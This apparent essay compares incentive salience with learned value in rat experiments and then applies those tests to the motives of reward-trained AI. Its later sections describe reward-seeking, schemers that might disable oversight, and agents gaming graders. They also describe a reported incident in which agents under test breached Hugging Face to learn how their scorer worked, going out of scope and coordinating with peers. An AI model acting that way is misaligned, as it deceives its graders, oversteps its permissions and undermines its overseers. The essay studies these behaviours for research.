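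Neuroscience News reports that in another recent study, from Morrison's laboratory, sign-trackers needed dopamine when the reward arrived to learn to value the cue. Neither increasing nor inhibiting dopamine at that moment affected goal-trackers. A prediction error would update a cached value when the reward arrives, so the result gives the learning account some support. It is also compatible with Robinson and Berridge's theory, in which each pairing with a reward renews the cue's incentive salience. Under either account, dopamine could matter both when the cue appears and when the reward arrives, so the timing alone can't decide between them.

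### Separate values for the lever and the tray

The argument from continued surprise assumes that a goal-tracker has a single expectation based on everything it knows. But a rat might instead store a separate value for each object it sees. The lever appears only shortly before food arrives, while the tray is always there, including during the long intervals when it is empty.

Suppose the food is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. If a rat attends to the lever, the lever's value rises towards 1, as in ordinary temporal-difference learning.

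Now suppose another rat attends to the tray and, between trials, checks it three times and finds nothing. Each empty visit cuts the tray's value by a fifth. After long training, the value just before food is *v*, the food raises it to 0.8*v* + 0.2, and three empty visits must bring it back to *v*:

*v* = 0.8³ × (0.8*v* + 0.2)

This gives a value of about 0.17.

| After long training | Rat that attends to the lever | Rat that attends to the tray |
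|---|---|---|
| Value of the object just before food | 1 | 0.17 |
| Prediction error when the lever appears | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction error when food arrives | 0 | 0.83 |

The error has moved from the food to the lever in the first rat but not in the second, much as dopamine release did in Flagel and colleagues' experiment. The second rat's error at the food stays at 0.83 however long the rat trains, even if it knows exactly when food will come. Real goal-trackers release some dopamine when the lever appears, so the table's zero for the second rat's error at the lever is too simple.

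We still have to explain why the second rat goes to the tray when the lever appears. According to Amaya and colleagues, the work of Lesaint and others has encouraged the view that goal-tracking relies more on a model and sign-tracking more on model-free learning, the kind that produces cached values. Rats might use both but give them different weights. If *w* is the weight on the stored value of an object, then

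Pull = *w* × stored value + (1 − *w*) × model-based value

Suppose the model assigns a value of 1 to approaching the tray, where the food will arrive, and 0 to approaching the lever. For a rat with *w* at 0.8, the lever's pull is 0.8 and the tray's is about 0.34, so it goes to the lever. For a second rat with *w* at 0.2, the lever's pull is 0.2 and the tray's is about 0.83, so it goes to the tray. Both rats have the same model and know equally well that food is coming.

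Learned values alone can therefore explain why rats that predict reward equally well differ in their attraction to the cue. A defender of incentive salience could call the first term "wanting", since it depends on dopamine and attaches to an object. But that term is a cached value, so the charge that incentive salience merely renames learned value would then be correct.

The explanation can be tested. Longer intervals between trials should give rats more time to find the tray empty, which would lower its stored value and make the lever relatively more attractive. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* examines how interval length affects a model of the two kinds of behaviour. Experimenters could also cover the tray between trials. Its stored value should then rise towards 1, and dopamine release when the food arrives should shrink in goal-trackers too. If dopamine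 release stayed high, the empty tray could not be the reason for their continued surprise.

Devaluation is a harder test, because a sign-tracker that relies mainly on a cached value for the lever should keep approaching it after the food it predicts becomes worthless. Morrison and colleagues' rats fit this prediction, but Amaya and colleagues' rats don't. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* replies that model-free learning doesn't have to produce rigid habits, since it can adjust to a devalued outcome through experience. That could explain a change in approach once the pellets return, but not a change in an extinction test held before the rats have experienced the lever and the devalued pellets together.

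The salt lever raises the same problem, because sign-trackers and goal-trackers both approached it the first time they saw it in their new bodily state. Keeping separate totals and weighting them by current need would solve the problem for salt, but not for an aversion to one particular food. To explain that aversion, the critic must again rely on a prediction of the outcome, even in sign-trackers.

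## Which results would refute the theory

Either side in this dispute can explain most results by adding an assumption. A critic can say that a prediction has become blurred, for example, and a defender can choose another value of kappa. We therefore have to write down the predictions before the experiment to find out whether either side is wrong.

### Four hypotheses and five tests

Hypotheses with the same letter in a row of this table predict the same result, so the test in that row can't tell them apart.

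| Test | One cached value | A total for each kind of reward, weighted by need | Full model-based value | Incentive salience separate from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salt lever appears during a rat's first sodium deficiency | Repels | Attracts (a) | Attracts (a) | Attracts (a) |
| Away from the lever, the rat learns that a bitter squirt now follows the sugar | Attracts as before (a) | Attracts as before (a) | Attracts less (b) | Either (a) or (b) |
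| A drug raises dopamine while a sugar cue is present | No change at first (a) | Attracts more, if dopamine signals need (b) | No change (a) | Attracts more (b) |
| Brain stimulation accompanies a cue for pain and nothing good | Repels (a) | Repels (a) | Repels (a) | May attract |
| After long training, illness makes the food worthless | Attracts as before (a) | Attracts as before (a) | Attracts less (b) | Attracts less, on the kappa model (b) |

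The salt lever has already ruled out a single cached value, but it can't choose among the other three.

Suppose a lever brings sugar worth 2. Then, in separate sessions without the lever, a bitter squirt worth −5 comes one step after the sugar. A rat with a full model would combine the two lessons and value the lever at 2 + 0.9 × (−5), or −2.5. A single cached value would stay at 2, and so would separate totals, because neither changes until the lever appears again. In their appendix, Dayan and Berridge treat this ability to account for a changed sequence as an advantage of having a model.

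The last term of the kappa formula is the stored value of whatever comes next. The formula would give −2.5 if the brain looks up that value, but 2 if the brain has stored only a total for the lever. The experimenter would also have to check that the rats still liked the sugar itself, because otherwise this would be an ordinary devaluation test.

The dopamine test separates the hypotheses less well than it seems to. Millidge and colleagues suggest that slow changes in dopamine could signal to the striatum how strong each need is, while quick bursts carry prediction errors. A drug that raised dopamine would then act like a stronger need, making a sugar cue more attractive without changing how much sugar the rat expected. A critic who believes in a full model could also say that dopamine helps value drive behaviour, which would move that cell from (a) to (b). The experiment with two cues in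 a row is more informative, because a stronger need for sugar should raise the value of both cues, but the drugs increased firing only to the late one.

In the test with pain, suppose a cue has a total of 2 for shock and the rat's need for shock is −1. The cue is then worth −2, and strengthening the need to −1.5 only lowers its value to −3, so attraction to the cue would count against all three rivals. Repulsion wouldn't count against incentive salience, because attraction is possible under that theory but not required. The nearest experiment so far used a shock rod, which predicted the light as well as the pain.

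*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* lists taste aversion among the cases where the additive form of the model should turn a reward from good to bad. A defender of the theory who accepts this can't also count a lever that stays attractive after devaluation as support.

No single row of the table separates all four hypotheses, and combining rows helps only partly. If rats approached the salt lever, ignored the bitter squirt and avoided the cue for pain, only the separate-totals hypothesis would predict exactly that pattern. But the pattern could also fit incentive salience, which allows either result in two of its cells.

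All the hypotheses in the table can explain why a cue's effect ends with the cue, although Zhang and colleagues propose using this result to tell incentive salience from a full model. In their transfer experiments, the cue lasted about 30 seconds, and the extra pressing faded as soon as the cue ended, although the drug was still acting. They find it odd that a brain with a full model would work out a new value for the sugar and then abandon it when the cue disappeared. But a full model would also assign a lower value to the moments after the cue, because sugar is no longer about to arrive.

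### Results that would count against incentive salience

The theory would be hard to defend if a cue's pull changed only after the animal had experienced the outcome in its new condition. In experiments with salt, the pull changed before the animal had that experience, as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues also report that amphetamine and sensitization increased firing to the late sugar cue on its first presentations, before the cue was paired with sugar again in the drugged condition.

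Results with familiar needs are similar. When Papageorgiou and colleagues let rats fill up on one reward, the lever for that reward triggered less dopamine release than the other lever on the first trial afterwards, as Millidge and colleagues point out. The old pattern returned when the rats were hungry again. The theory could still fail this test with another need that an animal has never felt, if anyone can find one. But passing the test does not favor incentive salience over a full model or separate totals, which also pass it.

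A more revealing result would be that the salt lever attracts newly salt-deficient rats just as strongly when a drug blocks their mesolimbic dopamine. Since such drugs can also slow a rat down, the experimenter would need the sugar lever as a check. For example, if the salt lever's pull on an untreated deficient rat is +3 and the sugar lever's is +2, the drug might reduce the sugar lever's pull to +1 but leave the salt lever's at +3.

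| What the blocker does | Salt lever | Sugar lever |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the salt lever's pull alone | +3 | +1 |
| Halves every pull | +1.5 | +1 |
| Stops the revaluation and halves what is left | −1 | +1 |

Only the result in the top row would refute the claim that dopamine makes the salt lever attractive. Both defenders and critics of the theory could explain the result in the middle row by saying that dopamine turns a new value into action. In the bottom row, the rat would still avoid the lever, though weakly. Dayan and Berridge note that animals need normal dopamine for fearful as well as appetitive preparation, so we shouldn't expect a rat whose dopamine is blocked to flee at full speed.

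In 2014, Dayan and Berridge proposed a related experiment, which would alter the signals that the prefrontal cortex sends to midbrain dopamine neurons and check whether instant revaluation still happens, but they reported no result. Verharen and colleagues later used drugs and recordings to study dopamine's part in salt appetite, which is close to the question but not the same as blocking dopamine when a salt cue first appears.

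In a 2026 preprint, *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues put salt solution into rats' mouths and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The infusions prompted appetitive behaviour only in sodium-deficient rats. In those that received enough salt to meet their need, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before the behaviour did. This makes it more plausible that dopamine helps salt motivate rats, but these rats could taste the salt, so the finding doesn't show what made Robinson and Berridge's lever attractive.

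If the salt lever remained attractive despite the blocker, a defender might say that a chemical other than dopamine was responsible. Zhang and colleagues describe the brain systems involved as "often involving dopamine", and opioid drugs can also make a cue more attractive. That reply would keep incentive salience as a psychological idea but give up much of the theory's account of the brain.

Incentive salience would be just a new name for learned Pavlovian value if every rise in a cue's attraction came with an equal rise in a separately measured prediction of reward. The shock-rod experiments didn't measure attraction and prediction at the same time. One way to measure the prediction alongside attraction would be to test what a rat learns from the reward when it arrives.

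Suppose a lever and its sugar are both worth 2, and brain stimulation raises the lever's pull to 4. If the rat now predicts something worth 4, the sugar produces a prediction error of 2 − 4 = −2, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the lever's stored value falls from 2 to 1. The next day, without stimulation, the lever should attract the rat less than it did originally. If the stimulation raised only "wanting", the rat still predicts 2 and gets 2, so the lever should attract it as much as before.

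Amphetamine would be a poor choice for this test, because the extra dopamine might mask the brain's signal that the sugar was worse than expected. Stimulating the amygdala might work better, but the experimenter would have to show that it didn't make the sugar taste better, perhaps by scoring the rats' facial reactions, because then the sugar would no longer be worse than expected.

One clear case in which a cue's attraction and the reward value it predicts did not rise together would show that incentive salience can be told apart from learned value. No single experiment can show that they always rise together, so experimenters should look where the theory predicts the largest gap. Zhang and colleagues expect it in animals with drug-sensitized dopamine systems, where a cue can drive behaviour far more strongly than the expected value of the reward would justify. If attraction and predicted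 value rose equally even in these animals, it would be hard to say what "wanting" adds to learned value.

### How to stop kappa from fitting everything

None of these tests can refute the theory if its defenders can choose kappa after seeing the result. Researchers can prevent this by estimating kappa from one cue or measure and using the same value to predict another.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the multiplying form for rats on a stimulant drug. To test it, an experimenter could first train undrugged rats on several levers that predict different numbers of sugar squirts. Suppose the rats nibble the one-squirt lever 10 times per presentation, the two-squirt lever 16 times, the three-squirt lever 20 times and the four-squirt lever 23 times. If we assume that four squirts are worth four times as much as one, we can use these counts as a scale to convert nibbles into value, without assuming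 that twice the nibbling means twice the pull.

The experimenter now gives the drug and tests the one-squirt lever only. The rats nibble it 16 times, as undrugged rats would nibble a two-squirt lever, so kappa is 2. With that number fixed, the formula has to predict the other cues:

| Cue, with the drug | Value predicted by multiplying | Nibbles predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One-squirt lever (used to find kappa) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 16 |
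| Two-squirt lever | 2 × 2 = 4 | 23 |
| Lever that predicts nothing | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The adding form would have fitted the one-squirt lever just as well, by adding 1. It would predict a value of 3 for the two-squirt lever, and therefore 20 nibbles. If the drug had merely made the rats chew more, we would expect them to also chew the lever that predicts nothing. If the rats nibbled the two-squirt lever only 17 times, both forms would be wrong, and changing kappa would not fix either.

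The formula also predicts that a cue one step before the lever will keep its learned value under the drug. This is a fair test only if the experimenter also fixes the discount factor in advance, because in the model, sensitization can change it.

A critic who says the drug doubled the predicted value of sugar would also expect 23 nibbles for the two-squirt lever. Fixing kappa therefore makes the theory testable, but we would still need something like the test for disappointment to show that kappa acts on "wanting" rather than on a prediction.

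With salt, fixing kappa can also separate rival theories. In the earlier example of two salt levers, the adding form put the strong-salt lever at +3 and the weak-salt lever at +4 for a deficient rat. If the strong-salt lever stands for two units of salt and the weak-salt lever for one, separate totals with a need of +1.5 put them at +3 and +1.5. Deficient rats should therefore choose the weak-salt lever under the adding form but the strong-salt lever under separate totals. An experimenter could see which lever they choose without measuring value.

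Before the test, a defender would also need a reason to use the additive form for salt. Duriez and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that taste and bodily state combine additively in sodium appetite. This provides some independent support, but the work concerns responses to a taste, not to a cue that predicts one.

Rival theories should also have their parameters estimated separately from the data they are meant to explain. When Millidge and colleagues simulated Papageorgiou and colleagues' experiment, they set the rats' needs for food and sugar to the values that best fitted the dopamine data. The model reproduced the general pattern, but the test would have been harder if they had estimated the needs from how much of each reward the rats would eat.

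### Learners that only look like planners

We can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about what produced it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed this with simulations of the two-step task, which researchers use to tell planning from habit.

On each trial, the subject chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to a place we can call room A, and action B to room B. On a minority of trials (30% in the original task), each action leads to the other room instead. The subject may then find a reward, and the chance of reward in each room changes over time.

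Unusual trials help distinguish a simple model-free learner from a planner. Suppose the subject chooses action A, unexpectedly ends up in room B and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner repeats action A because a reward followed it, whereas a planner switches to action B because it knows that B usually leads to that room. Researchers therefore often treat this switch as a sign of planning.

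Akam and colleagues built two learners that make the switch without planning. One treats the end of the last trial as a cue for the next choice. It learns four habits: after a reward in room A, choose A; after a reward in room B, choose B; after nothing in room A, choose B; and after nothing in room B, choose A. On the trial just described, it switches to B as the planner does, but without computing where either action leads.

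The other learner estimates which room is currently the better one and has a fixed habit for each answer. In a simplified version of the task, the better room gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse room 20%, and the rooms swap roles from time to time. If the learner begins with no idea which is better, one reward in room A raises its confidence in room A to 80%:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

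A second reward there raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance that the rooms have just swapped. The learner then chooses A out of habit.

The number of rewards earned doesn't distinguish the learner that tracks the better room from the planner. In the simplified task, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59.4%, but the learner that tracks the better room did about as well as the planner. In the original task, planning gave no advantage over simple model-free learning, since the planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and the simple learner on 55.8%.

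The simplified task can make the simple learner look like a planner. When this learner strongly prefers an action, that action is usually the right one, and the learner will probably repeat it whatever the outcome. Right choices also lead more often to outcomes after which a planner would repeat its choice, such as a reward in the usual room. In a standard analysis, the simple learner's repeated choices therefore wrongly look like planning. Akam and colleagues removed this error by also accounting for whether each choice was right.

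That correction doesn't distinguish the two more sophisticated learners from a planner. Looking at earlier trials does distinguish the one with four habits, because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's choices also depend on earlier ones. It doesn't distinguish the learner that tracks the better room. Akam and colleagues could tell that learner from the planner by testing which model fitted the simulated choices better, but researchers can only compare models they have thought of.

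A better remedy is to change the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports a version in which the links between actions and places sometimes reverse, so that A now usually leads to room B. A learner with the habit of choosing A when room A is better then usually ends up in the wrong room, while a planner that has noticed the reversal chooses B. The paper also reports that long training makes people's apparent planning resistant to a distracting mental task, which normally disrupts planning. These people may have turned a plan into a habit.

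Separate totals and a full model of the salt lever both predict that a salt-deficient rat will approach the lever, so telling them apart takes another test, such as the one with the bitter squirt.

A rat could also appear to "want" the shock rod if it had learned one value for the rod with the laser on and another for the rod with the laser off. It could then lose interest when the experimenters switched the laser off and return when they switched it on again, even if the stimulation added nothing to either learned value. This explanation requires the rat to have learned a positive value for the rod with the laser on, despite the shocks.

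An experimenter could test it by first teaching rats, with the laser off, that a rod which slides into the chamber gives shocks. The laser would then come on for the first time as the rod appeared, wherever the rat was standing, so approaching the rod would earn no extra light. The rat also could not yet have learned a value for the rod and the light together. If it approached the rod on that first occasion, neither the value of the light itself nor a separate learned value for the rod with the light on would explain why.

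## Reading the motives of reward-trained AI systems from behaviour

Researchers who train AI systems by reward face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a training program gives it a number called the reward, and the system changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Developers use this method to train game-playing programs and to further train language models that have already learned from huge amounts of text.

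A trained system may keep pursuing a result because training left it with a stored disposition to do so, which would work much like a cached value. It may pursue the result because it predicts what will follow, as a rat with a model does. Or it may pursue the reward itself and use the result only as a way to get it. In the rat experiments, the reward was the sugar or the salt. For an AI system, it is a number in the training program, so the system could in principle pursue the number and ignore the task.

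*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a game-playing agent received a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have noticed this by watching the agent play.

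### One booking, three motives

Imagine an assistant that books train tickets for a traveller who has a suitcase and wants to spend as little as possible. It can choose a slow train for £20, a slightly faster one for £35 or an express for £60. In training, luggage is free on all three, and the program that assigns the reward (the grader) gives 1 for the lowest fare and 0 for anything else. The trained assistant always buys the £20 ticket.

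An AI assistant trained by reward to book travel may simply have a disposition to buy the lowest fare, or it may be trying to save the traveller money or to get a 1 from the grader. All three assistants would make the same bookings in training and earn the same rewards, so we can't tell from the training record which one we have.

To find out, we can stop the training and give the assistant a new piece of information before its next booking.

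| What the assistant reads | Stored disposition | Aims to save money | Aims for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | £20 ticket | £20 ticket | £20 ticket |
| The £20 ticket now has a £40 luggage fee, which the grader ignores | £20 ticket | £35 ticket | £20 ticket |
| The grader now rewards the fastest train, but the traveller still wants to save money | £20 ticket | £20 ticket | £60 ticket |

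The two messages separate the three motives only when used together. Like the injections that made the rats sodium deficient, they change what a choice is worth before the assistant has experienced the result. As with the rats, the response to examine is the first one after the change, when the assistant has not yet learned from a new reward or a complaint from the traveller.

An assistant that can't add £40 to £20 would also keep buying the £20 ticket. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals, so its experiments begin with ordinary tests of capability. We could test the booking assistant by asking it in a separate session what each ticket costs in total.

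The opposite mistake is to credit the assistant with a prediction when it has only a more complicated habit. If its training included many hidden fees, it may have learned to add up every number next to a ticket. One correct switch wouldn't rule this out, just as behaviour that looked like planning in the two-step task could be produced by simulated habits.

### Does training by reward produce a reward-seeker?

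Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems trained by reward will probably not make reward their main goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI system whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Early in training, processes that deal with rubbish and bins guide the system's behaviour, so the reward strengthens those processes. It could strengthen a process aimed at the button only if that process already affected what the system did. The system should therefore end up wanting the rubbish put away. If it later learned how the button worked, it would have a reason not to press it, since doing so would train the system to press buttons instead of tidying.

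Turner later corrected the claim that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, saying this is not true in general. His revised claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He also added a note that the essay is about model-free training methods.

Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it need not favour those that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system gets its reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people who care mainly about passing on their genes.

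This reply shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but doesn't show that it is unlikely. The argument about early training is also weaker for language models, which can learn about rewards and graders from text before any reward training starts. A language model could generate the thought "this answer will score well" from the start of reward training, and the reward could then strengthen that thought. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when a system learns from text first.

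He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. This definition is useful because we can test it. However, a system can meet it without representing reward at all, for example if it has a stored habit of doing whatever a grader is said to like. A critic of incentive salience would recognize the problem, since a definition based on choices doesn't specify what produces them.

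The behavioural selection model starts from the objection that Turner rejected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes it as a way to identify the internal patterns whose behaviour in training makes them most likely to remain in the finished system. It gives three main candidates. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A "schemer" wants influence after training to help it achieve some other long-term goal. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering users or writing code that contains the expected test answers.

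All three would exploit a faulty grader in training, but they would behave differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable human oversight once it had the chance. A kludge would be less likely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently, because its aims fit the situations it met in training.

The booking test can't identify a schemer, an assistant that wants to survive training and gain influence, because a schemer would also buy the £60 ticket when told that the grader rewards speed. We could add a third message saying that the grader will still give a score but nobody will use it to train or choose an assistant. An assistant that values the score for its own sake should still buy the £60 ticket, while a schemer that believed the message would have no reason to. However, a schemer would have good reason to doubt the message, so it might buy the ticket anyway.

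The model's own follow-up describes gaps in it. The model leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, which might turn out to be the main influence on them. Motives could also change after training, as systems gain better memory and communicate with one another, so a test given on the day of release might reveal little about the same system a year later.

### What the salt rats suggest about AI

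Steven Byrnes's *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) uses Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment to discuss "inner alignment", the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal its designers intended. Evolution had, in a sense, given the rats the goal of seeking salt when they lacked it. They pursued that goal the first time they needed salt, although they had never been rewarded for doing so.

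Byrnes argued that no system could do this if it learned about reward only from past rewards. That excludes all model-free systems and some model-based ones, such as the game-playing program MuZero. A system that could apply its true reward function to imagined outcomes would succeed. But Byrnes doubted that a rat could apply its reward function this way, because its real reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, hormones and several brain regions.

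He suggested instead that one part of the brain learns to detect thoughts about salt in another part. An inborn circuit then turns this signal into a reward if the body is short of sodium. For an AI system, the counterpart would be a module that learned to read the system's internal activity and rewarded it when that activity concerned the right things.

Byrnes has since marked the essay as deprecated, with "lots of mistakes and confusions". One mistake was calling the rats' behaviour a foresighted plan, since, as he later pointed out, nibbling the lever never produced any salt. The rats could also have approached the lever without any plan if they stored a separate total for each kind of reward, so the experiment is weaker evidence for imagination than the essay suggested.

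It still shows that we may not be able to predict what a learner will do next, even from a complete record of its past rewards. The rats' inborn response to salt gave the lever a value they had not learned in training. The text a language model learns from before reward training could have a similar effect. For example, it might give the booking assistant a reason to avoid a railway company that the grader had never penalized.

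### Planning in a system that nobody trained to plan

A system trained with a model-free method may have more than stored dispositions, so its training method may be a poor guide to its motives. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that an agent trained this way plans when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

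Bush and colleagues first used probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for concepts that a planner would need. They then examined how plans formed inside the agent. Finally, they altered those plans and confirmed that the agent's behaviour changed. The plans appeared at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before it moved. Bush and colleagues describe the planning process as closely resembling a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

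*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar result with a more cautious interpretation. A probe could read the direction in which the agent would push each box, and changing the relevant activity changed the pushes. In one puzzle, the agent first planned to push a box down and right, then revised the plan. But the researchers found no sign that the agent held several plans at once or compared their values, and they considered the evidence for search very limited.

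Both studies found that a model-free method can produce a system that represents its future actions, so knowing the training method isn't enough to tell what kind of system it produced. Neither showed that the agent works out what success is worth. An agent could plan every push in detail and still put boxes on targets after doing so had become pointless. To test the Sokoban agent for this, an experimenter would have to make one target worthless without retraining the agent, which is difficult because the agent can't read a message telling it about the change.

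### Testing language models

It is much easier to give new information to a language model than to an animal. But some tests of models' goals measure persistence, much as researchers measure "wanting" in animals by effort. In one task in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), the model builds a tower from 15 blocks. The tower falls when it reaches a certain height, and the model can then give up or start again. In another task, the model can measure a height any number of times, although each measurement adds less information than the one before.

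The paper points out that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a long series of measurements may reflect a habit rather than a decision. A rat's continued pressing in an extinction test is ambiguous in the same way. *From personas to intentions* argues that most existing methods describe how a model behaves without separating rival hypotheses about its motives. Training could then improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its motives.

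Højmark and colleagues' study comes closer to the booking test. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which summarizes the study, notes that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves just like one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader by training it further on synthetic documents, so that the grader's supposed preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the model did what the grader preferred and how often it did what the users or developers preferred. The models they tested included intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused stretch of reinforcement learning.

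Suppose we train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders prefer long answers, and another on documents saying that they prefer short ones. Users always ask for short answers. If the first copy gives long answers 50% of the time and the second 20%, beliefs about the grader account for the difference of 30 percentage points. The remaining 20 points might come from a stored disposition to write at length. We couldn't work this out from a single copy, because we wouldn't know how many of its long answers it would have given whatever it believed about graders.

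This is a good way to separate reward-seeking from concern for the user, but it isn't quite revaluation by information alone, because training on documents changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The documents could create a new habit, such as writing long answers whenever a task looks like a test, without giving the model a reason to care about the grader. An experimenter could check for this by training another copy on documents that attribute the same preference to someone whose opinion has no effect on the reward. If that copy also began to write long answers, the documents would have taught it a habit.

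The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval as a means to something else, because both should follow what they believe the grader prefers.

### Why did OpenAI's agents want information about the scorer?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

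The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. This was far too much to read, so they had other AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have more than one label.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
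|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agents had to choose one main motive, they chose understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60% of the agents they labelled, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR notes that the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want earlier attempts to see how the scorer had graded them.

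The agents' behaviour before the attack is better evidence than the labels. They had already found a way to produce the proof of success that their tasks required. But their instructions said they would fail unless they used the intended method, and they thought the scorer would check, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer because of what they had read, without first submitting the proof and seeing it fail. This looks like revaluation by information, and a simple disposition to submit any valid proof can't explain it.

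We can't tell from the agents' behaviour why they wanted to pass. An agent might want a high score for its own sake, or it might want to complete the task and think that getting a high score is what completing it means. It might also have a stored disposition to look for loopholes when a task seems impossible, as many of these tasks were. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it", which could fit any of these explanations.

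Some agents also took risks that a pure reward-seeker would avoid. They volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents information. Many of them thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have expected to lose little by volunteering. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could have made them inclined to help. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

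METR acknowledges that the labels are weak and that its staff had no time to inspect them carefully. The labelling agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Written reasoning is also a kind of self-report, and like a person's rating of how much they want a snack, it may leave out what drives the choice.

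The investigators couldn't test their interpretation on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and METR could not query it. With access, they could have given copies of the model the same impossible task in a sealed test environment and told half of them that the scorer would accept any valid proof. In that half, agents that wanted only to pass should submit the proof and stop. Agents that kept investigating the scorer would need some other motive, such as curiosity or helping the other agents.

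### What behaviour can't settle

Even a perfect series of such tests would not by itself determine a system's goals, because behaviour depends on both what the system wants and how it chooses. Suppose a system always chooses A over B. Three different descriptions would predict every choice correctly. The system could value A at 1 and B at 0 and pick the higher value, value A at 0 and B at 1 and pick the lower, or value both at 0 and follow a fixed rule to choose A.

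More data of the same kind doesn't help. If a message makes the system switch to B, we can reverse the two values in the first and second descriptions and add a rule to the third for what to do after that message. The booking test avoids this problem only by assuming that the assistant is reasonably good at getting what it wants. We can support that assumption with evidence from other tasks or from the system's internal activity, but not from the bookings alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines both kinds of evidence. It tests whether an agent's behaviour stays the same when a grid is altered in ways that keep the task equally hard, and it uses probes to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasons.

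Language models present a further difficulty because their training text already describes how people respond to all sorts of events. A model can therefore produce the expected response without having the process that causes it in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss this problem in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* They reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, and none had ruled it out. One study they mention described chatbots that kept betting on a losing slot machine as addicted. Such betting could reflect "wanting", but a chatbot could also keep betting because its instructions hinted at hidden patterns.

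The salt experiment avoided this problem because the rats had never been short of sodium before the test. It is much harder to find a situation that a language model's training text has not covered, but experimenters could invent one. They could use rewards to teach an agent that a meaningless symbol brings tokens of a made-up kind, then tell it, without mentioning the symbol, that those tokens have become worthless. The agent would have to combine the two facts to avoid the symbol. Avoiding it would be good evidence that the agent predicts outcomes, but not evidence of incentive salience.

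To test for incentive salience, we would need to change how strongly a cue attracts without changing the predicted outcome. Schulz and Scheuber explain that a language model's response depends on its weights, the text in front of it and some randomness. The text is the nearest thing to a bodily state, because it can change the response at once and its effect disappears in a new conversation. But a message about a luggage fee, for example, also changes what the assistant should predict. Dopamine has no obvious counterpart in the model. Reward changes the weights during training, and an ordinary model in use no longer receives a reward when it makes a choice.

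Researchers could instead alter a model's internal activity directly, which would be more like giving a rat a drug or switching on a laser. Suppose such a change made the booking assistant buy the £20 ticket despite the £40 fee, while it still correctly predicted a total of £60 and still said that the traveller wanted to save money. Its choice would then no longer follow from its prediction, much as Berridge thinks rats were attracted to the shock rod even though they expected pain. But the change might only have strengthened a habit of buying the lowest fare, and without an established counterpart to mesolimbic dopamine we would have no independent reason to call the effect "wanting".
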